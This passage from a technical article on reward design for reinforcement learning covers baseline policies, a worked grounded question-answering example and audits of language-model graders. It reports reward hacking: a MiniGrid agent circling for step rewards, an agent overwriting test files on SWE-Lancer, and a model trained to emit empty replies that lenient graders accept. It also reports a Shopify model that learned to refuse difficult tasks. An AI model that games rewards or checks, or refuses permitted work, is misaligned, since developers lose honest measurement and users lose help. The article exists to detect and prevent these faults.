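Random rewards changed almost nothing, so the drop from 24.1% to 2.5% came from the content of the reward. The improvement in obedience was smaller and missed the 60% target set in advance, so the paper doesn't claim that training can make the model reliably obedient.

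They don't claim the 3.5-point gain in accuracy either, even though the random-reward copy scored about three points less than the others. In an earlier experiment, they fine-tuned one model three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gain is well within that 7.7-point range.

The same experiment is a reason for some caution about the answer line, because 10%, 41% and 3% of replies lacked one across the three seeds. Those runs used supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, and all the RL copies started from one model. But each reward had only one RL run, so the study doesn't measure how much the RL results vary with the seed. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the three copies with real rewards all ended below 6%.

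### Testing the reward before training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tried to exploit their reward before training on it. They wrote 28 tests, each using a prepared reply or pair of replies with a known fault. One reply contained only the answer line. Another was fluent Greek without any calculation, and a third was a version of that Greek text ten times as long. Others listed many numbers so that one might match, or exploited Greek number formatting, in which 17.500 means seventeen and a half thousand. The tests also required a reply that disobeyed a language instruction to score lower than one that obeyed it.

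These attacks are canned submissions, like those Zhang, Motaali and colleagues sent to ComtradeBench, but the developers ran these before training and found three exploits in the draft reward. The fluent text without any calculation had earned full marks, so the developers required the reasoning to contain at least one intermediate value other than the answer. They didn't set a minimum length, which the longer version would have passed.

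Prepared replies can't expose every fault. In a pilot run, the language instruction never reached the reward function, so the component for obeying it always scored 0, but the program reported no error. A test that calls the reward function directly still passes, because the test supplies the instruction itself. Kirouane and Petrocheilos added one check that blocks training if the instructions are missing and another that confirms afterwards that the reward function received them.

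The same kind of test could have caught both ExecAssist's Sunday meeting and an exploit described in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The paper used an LLM to write rewards for small neural networks learning MiniGrid tasks. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the LLM's rewards gave the agent 0.02 for each forward step. The trained agent collected a high reward by walking in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

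An episode in the standard version of this maze can last 640 steps. A policy that walks in circles for the whole episode, moving forward on half the steps, earns a reward of 6.4. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 and ends the episode. Scoring that fixed policy with the draft reward would have revealed the problem before any training.

Control agents trained without extra rewards averaged 2.3%, so the 5% under the flawed reward could be mistaken for a doubling of success. Control agents trained with a human-written reward reached the goal every time, which shows that the task was well within the learning program's ability.

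Wang and colleagues used short training runs to find bad rewards written by an LLM. After 500 episodes, their program warned the LLM and asked for a revision if the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. With this and other feedback, the average success rate reached 97.6%, compared with 58.3% for rewards the LLM wrote in one attempt. The two methods also used different prompts, so the warnings don't account for the whole difference. When the LLM got a fixed list of common mistakes and the raw scores but no warnings, the average was 87.6%, a difference from 97.6% that could be due to chance.

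A short run can reveal exploits that nobody thought to write a test for. It can also raise false alarms, because an agent that is learning normally may collect intermediate rewards before it first reaches the goal. In a small test on another maze, KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues switched off the warning about high reward and low success, and the average success rate over three seeds rose from 71% to 100%.

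## Choosing a set of baselines for a grounded question-answering reward

A developer can score fixed policies with a draft reward before training anything. In grounded question answering, a few policies of two or three lines each are enough to find the reward's most common faults. The next four subsections work through an invented example, with round numbers so that readers can check the arithmetic.

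### The reward and the policies

The environment holds 100 questions, each with a passage. The passage answers 70 of them and leaves 30 unanswerable. A refusal earns 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 on an answerable one. Any other reply earns

reward = 0.4 · correct + 0.3 · grounded + 0.3 · quoted

Each term is 0 or 1. "Correct" is 1 if the reply contains the reference answer, "grounded" is 1 if the passage supports the reply, and "quoted" is 1 if the supporting quotation appears word for word in the passage. On an unanswerable question, "correct" is always 0, but the other two terms can still be 1.

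The set has four heuristic baselines, plus a random policy and an oracle to mark the ends of the scale:

```
first_sentence(question, passage):
    s = first sentence of passage
    return answer s, quotation s

best_overlap(question, passage):
    s = sentence sharing the most words with question
    return answer s, quotation s

whole_passage(question, passage):
    return answer passage, quotation passage

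refuse(question, passage):
    return "the passage does not say"

random_sentence(question, passage):
    s = sentence drawn at random from passage
    return answer s, quotation s

oracle(question, passage, key):
    if key is empty: return "the passage does not say"
    return answer key, quotation the sentence that supports key
```

The first sentence contains the answer to 20% of the answerable questions, the best-overlap sentence contains the answer to 60%, and the whole passage contains the answer to all of them. The model answers 80% of the answerable questions correctly and the other 20% wrongly. It refuses 70% of the unanswerable questions. Even its wrong answers come from the passage and include a genuine quotation.

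### Three versions of the reward

Under the additive reward, the three copying policies always earn 0.6 for being grounded and quoted, plus 0.4 when they are correct. The first-sentence policy is correct on 14 of the 100 questions, so it averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.656. The best-overlap policy is correct on 42 and averages 0.768. The whole-passage policy is correct on 70 and averages 0.88. The refusal policy averages 0.30, the share of unanswerable questions.

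The model's average comes from four kinds of reply:

| What the model does | Questions | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 56 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers an answerable question wrongly | 14 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Refuses an unanswerable question | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers an unanswerable question | 9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average over 100 questions | | 0.908 | 0.77 |

A score of 0.908 looks excellent until it stands next to the 0.88 that a policy earns by returning the passage unread.

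The obvious repair is to gate the reward on correctness:

reward = correct · (0.4 + 0.3 · grounded + 0.3 · quoted)

A wrong answer now earns nothing, however good its quotation. But the whole-passage policy still "contains" every answer, so a second repair has to change what counts as correct. One option is to replace the gated formula's 0-or-1 "correct" term with word-overlap F1, which SQuAD uses. Suppose reference answers are 3 words long, sentences are 20 and passages are 100, and a reply without the answer shares no words with it. A sentence that contains the answer has a precision of 3/20 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.26. A whole passage has a precision of 3/100 and the same recall, for an F1 of 0.058. The model's correct answers match the reference exactly, so their F1 is 1.

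| Policy | Additive | Gated | Gated, with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.656 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Best-overlap sentence | 0.768 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Whole passage | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model | 0.908 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Oracle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's normalised score | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Gating alone doesn't change the model's normalised score, which is its position between the whole-passage policy and the oracle. For any policy in the table that never refuses an answerable question, the additive score equals 0.6 plus 0.4 times the gated score, so gating widens the gaps between these policies' scores by the same factor.

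Gating the reward changes the incentive to refuse. Under the additive reward, a model that can't find the answer still gets 0.6 for copying any sentence, so refusing has a higher expected reward only if the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. Under the gated reward, refusing has a higher expected reward whenever the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right.

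The F1 fix works only if F1 multiplies the whole reward. If a developer applies F1 only to the 0.4 component and the gate still passes any reply that contains the answer, the whole-passage policy scores 0.44 and remains the strongest baseline.

F1 also penalises correct answers that use more words than the reference. If the model put each 3-word answer in a 9-word sentence, its F1 on those questions would drop to 0.5 and its average reward to 0.49. The oracle's score wouldn't show this drop, because the oracle returns the reference answer word for word. Limiting reply length is a less precise alternative. With a 30-word limit, the whole-passage policy would get a gated reward of 0, but the best-overlap policy would still get 0.42.

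Developers can also repair the questions by asking for answers that the passage doesn't state. The Harlow footbridge passage never contains "1976", so a reader has to add two years to 1974 to get it. All three copying policies fail on such questions, even when any reply containing the answer counts as correct.

### Why the floor is a maximum over the set

The strongest baseline is the whole-passage policy under the first two rewards and the refusal policy under the third. A developer who ran only the refusal policy would have seen a harmless-looking 0.30 under all three and missed both faults. With only the whole-passage policy, the developer would have seen the score fall from 0.88 to 0.04 and wrongly concluded that a policy that can't read could earn almost no reward. The floor has to be the highest score among the baselines, and the developer has to recompute it after every change to the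 reward.

τ-bench has a real counterpart of the whole-passage policy in the agent that outputs all the data. Running it as well as the do-nothing agent raised the floor on the retail tasks by more than half.

A combination of simple rules can score higher than any of them alone. Suppose a policy returns the whole passage unless the question shares fewer than two words with every sentence, in which case it refuses. If it refuses half of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones, it scores 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78 under the gated reward. That is higher than the model's 0.77, although neither rule scores above 0.70 alone.

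A set of answering policies also can't reveal every way to earn reward. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent on SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, could score 100% without solving any task by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. A policy that only returns text would not have exposed this.

### What gating costs in training

The additive reward can rise substantially without any gain in correctness. For example, a model early in training that gets 5% of the answerable questions right, but whose replies are neither grounded nor quoted, averages 0.02 on those questions. If it learns only to support every reply with a genuine quotation, its average rises to 0.62. Under the gated reward, the same change raises the average only from 0.02 to 0.05.

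The drawback is a sparser reward. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of eight replies contains no correct one is (1 − p)⁸. That is 6% when p is 30%, 66% when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%. Every reply in such a group earns 0, so the model learns nothing from it. Under the additive reward, the model could still learn to quote from the same group, as long as some replies quoted properly and others didn't.

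Developers can monitor this with two statistics from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of language models as graders in RL. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every reply gets the same reward. The tie rate is the share of reply pairs within a group that have equal rewards, averaged over groups. With a reward of 0 or 1, a group of eight replies with one correct is not uniform, but 21 of its 28 pairs are tied.

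Starting with a condition that the model can soon meet can keep the reward from being too sparse. OpenEnv's *DIPG Safety Environment (DIPGSafetyEnv)* trains models to answer medical questions from a supplied text about a childhood brain tumour. An earlier version of its reward scored the reasoning and the supporting quotation straight away, but the model struggled to learn the required format, and the grader couldn't parse its replies. The current version checks the format first. In the documented configuration, a reply with a format error loses 10 points and isn't scored further, while a perfectly formatted reply earns 10 points and is then scored on the other rewards.

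A fixed rule can pass a gate like this. A template that has the right layout and quotes the first sentence of the text would earn the 10 points and the reward for a genuine quotation. It belongs in the set of baselines for any environment with a layout gate. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes another such reward, for extracting facts from military press releases. A reply that isn't valid structured data scores 0, and any other reply scores the fraction of fields it gets right. The article lists the correct fields for four example releases. A constant policy that returned the first release's answer for the other three would get 6 of their 15 fields right.

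Developers can also teach a model to pass the gate before RL begins. *SQLEnv*, an OpenEnv contest entry, trains a model with 0.6 billion parameters to answer questions by exploring an unfamiliar database. The developer, who publishes as hjerpe, first fine-tuned it on 347 single steps, about half of which asked for a description of a table. The model then only asked for descriptions, so its attempts at each question were identical and GRPO had no differences to learn from. When hjerpe fine-tuned it on 120 complete episodes instead, the average reward in RL rose from about −0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.7.

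SQLEnv also rewards partial progress, through potential-based shaping. A function Φ measures how close a state is to the answer, and the reward for each step is Φ(new state) − Φ(old state). Over an episode these differences add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so a policy gains nothing by moving back and forth. When hjerpe tried a cap on total progress rewards instead, the agent explored endlessly and never answered. SQLEnv rounds and clips the differences, which weakens the mathematical guarantee. hjerpe also didn't test whether the model could have learned from the final reward alone.

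After the F1 repair, refusal becomes the strongest baseline, so the training risk is now that the model learns to refuse. *Reward design for RL* cites a case at Shopify, where a model being trained for the Sidekick assistant learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

### Random and oracle policies in SQLEnv

SQLEnv is one of the few hackathon environments with published scores for both a random policy and an oracle policy. Each policy played 50 episodes of at most 15 steps. SQLEnv's evaluator accepts any policy and reports the success rate, average reward and average number of steps. The contest's judges counted such an evaluator in an entry's favour, according to *OpenEnv Challenge*, the project's list of deliverables.

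| Policy | Accuracy | Average reward | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0.247 | 15.0 |
| Trained model | About 30% | About 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Oracle | 100% | 1.168 | 3.5 |

A correct answer earns a reward of 1, but the random policy never gave a correct answer, so all of its reward came from exploring. A reward of 0.35 is only 0.11 after normalisation, but without the random policy's row, a reader might think it was a third of the available reward.

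This is much lower than the model's accuracy of 30%, probably because the rows come from two versions of the reward. hjerpe's *Blog Material* lists a reward of 0.02 for a successful action and a penalty of 0.02 for every step, so describing a table should give a net reward of 0. In the sample episodes of the random and oracle policies, it gives 0.015, which would match a step penalty of only 0.005. The totals of 1.15 and 1.13 in two sample episodes of the trained model fit a step penalty of 0.02.

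With a penalty of 0.02, the random policy would average about 0.04 and the oracle about 1.15. The trained model's normalised score would be 0.28, close to its accuracy. The change would also explain why the untrained model appears to do worse than random play. Its test averages were low, between 0.007 and 0.061, mostly because the evaluator couldn't parse its replies.

Random play isn't the floor either. Under the reward in the random policy's sample episode, a new query that runs without error earns 0.025 even if it makes no progress. A script that ran 14 different trivial queries before giving a wrong answer would earn 0.35, as much as the trained model, or 0.14 with the higher step cost.

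The untrained model's accuracy isn't a stable reference point either. According to the notes, it scored 50% with three worked examples in the prompt, after hjerpe fixed a mismatch between the training and testing prompt formats. In the later 50-episode tests, also with three examples, it scored 0%. hjerpe doesn't reconcile the two figures, and the reported improvement to about 30% is measured from the 0%.

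### When the grader is a language model

Many environments use a language model to decide whether a reply is correct or grounded. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) showed that a constant reply, unrelated to the request, could earn top scores on three popular benchmarks that use such graders.

Those benchmarks had no reference answers for most requests. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested graders that did receive a reference answer, as a grader for grounded question answering normally would. The researchers answered five sets of reasoning questions with ten replies that had no content, such as a blank space, a colon or the word "Solution". The table gives the share of these replies that each grader accepted as correct.

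| Grader | Average | Worst case for one reply on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained as a grader | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had learned to reply with a short opening phrase and no solution, and its grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding these replies. They made the retrained grader in the last row by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Its agreement with human judgements stayed high.

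The rates vary so much between datasets that a developer has to test the grader on the environment's own questions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of empty replies on one set of general questions and 28.2% on competition mathematics. Some apparent remedies help one grader and make another worse. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

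Graders from 2026 still accept many wrong answers. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) asked three models to judge code patches that 35 agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% of the patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash 65.7% and GPT-5 mini 66.0%. If the tests wrongly reject some good patches, the true error rates are lower. The patches were real attempts to fix the faults, so these figures don't show whether GPT-6 Sol would accept an answer that is only a colon.

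The same study shows why a developer can't correct for a lenient grader by subtracting a baseline's score. On the same tasks, the graders accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. So a grader that rejects every empty reply may still accept a strong model's mistakes. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends separate evidence on null tests, where there is nothing real to detect, and on usefulness for the task. In its 102-item study, the results passed every null test but missed both strict standards for usefulness.

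In grounded question answering, the whole-passage and blank-reply policies test whether a grader accepts long or empty replies. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker graders may accept very long wrong answers as correct. The grader also needs the passage. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested graders on two collections of hallucinated answers. A Claude Opus model reached an F1 of 0.217 without the source text, and a Gemini model reached 0.336 with it.

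### Choosing baselines to flatter a model

A sceptic may object that a developer can make any model look good by comparing it with a weak rule. The invented example supports this objection, because the model's normalised score under the gated reward is 0.73 when measured from the first-sentence policy alone but 0.23 when measured from the whole set of baselines.

Using the highest baseline score as the floor limits this freedom, because adding a baseline can raise the floor but never lower it. A developer can then make the model look better only by leaving baselines out. Fixing the set before the first run and reporting every member prevents the developer from dropping a policy that scores well. The developer could still choose weak baselines at the start, so they should also publish the questions and the grader so that others can add policies and compute a new floor.

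*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* lists each numerical prediction made in advance, with its threshold, result and verdict. One prediction required a correlation of at least 0.30 on two datasets. The correlations were −0.02 and 0.02, and the paper lists the prediction as failed. Another required a difference of at least 0.08 and passed with 0.138, and the paper also reports the confidence interval, −0.02 to 0.30. A table of baselines could use the same format, with one row per policy and none left out.

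Critics can bias the comparison in the other direction by adding a script that encodes its author's solution to the task. That script's score, like the ComtradeBench script's, is worth reporting but doesn't set the floor.

The maximum also has a small upward bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If five policies each had a true score of 0.30 and independent errors on 100 questions, the best observed score would average about 0.35. A developer can avoid this by finding the strongest policy on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The model's score should also have an error bar. The model's lead of 0.07 over the whole-passage policy under the gated reward has a standard error of about 0.06 on 100 questions, so it could easily be due to chance. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only MLE-bench reported any measure of statistical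 significance.

Every policy should be evaluated on the same questions, with the same version of the reward and the same step limit. SQLEnv's evaluator helps keep the questions the same by seeding each episode with the run's seed plus the episode's number. But the example code in hjerpe's notes starts the random policy at seed 0 and the trained model at seed 42, which would give them mostly different episodes. A developer who changes a reward constant has to rerun every baseline as well as the model.

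Scores should also appear separately for each type of task. Under the final reward in the invented example, the policies divide as follows:

| Policy | 70 answerable questions | 30 unanswerable questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Best-overlap sentence | 0.16 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Whole passage | 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

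The refusal policy beats the model on the unanswerable questions only because it refuses every question, so the comparison that matters is between whole rows. A second model could also average 0.77 by answering 67 of the 70 answerable questions correctly and refusing 10 of the 30 unanswerable ones, even though it would make up answers to the other 20.
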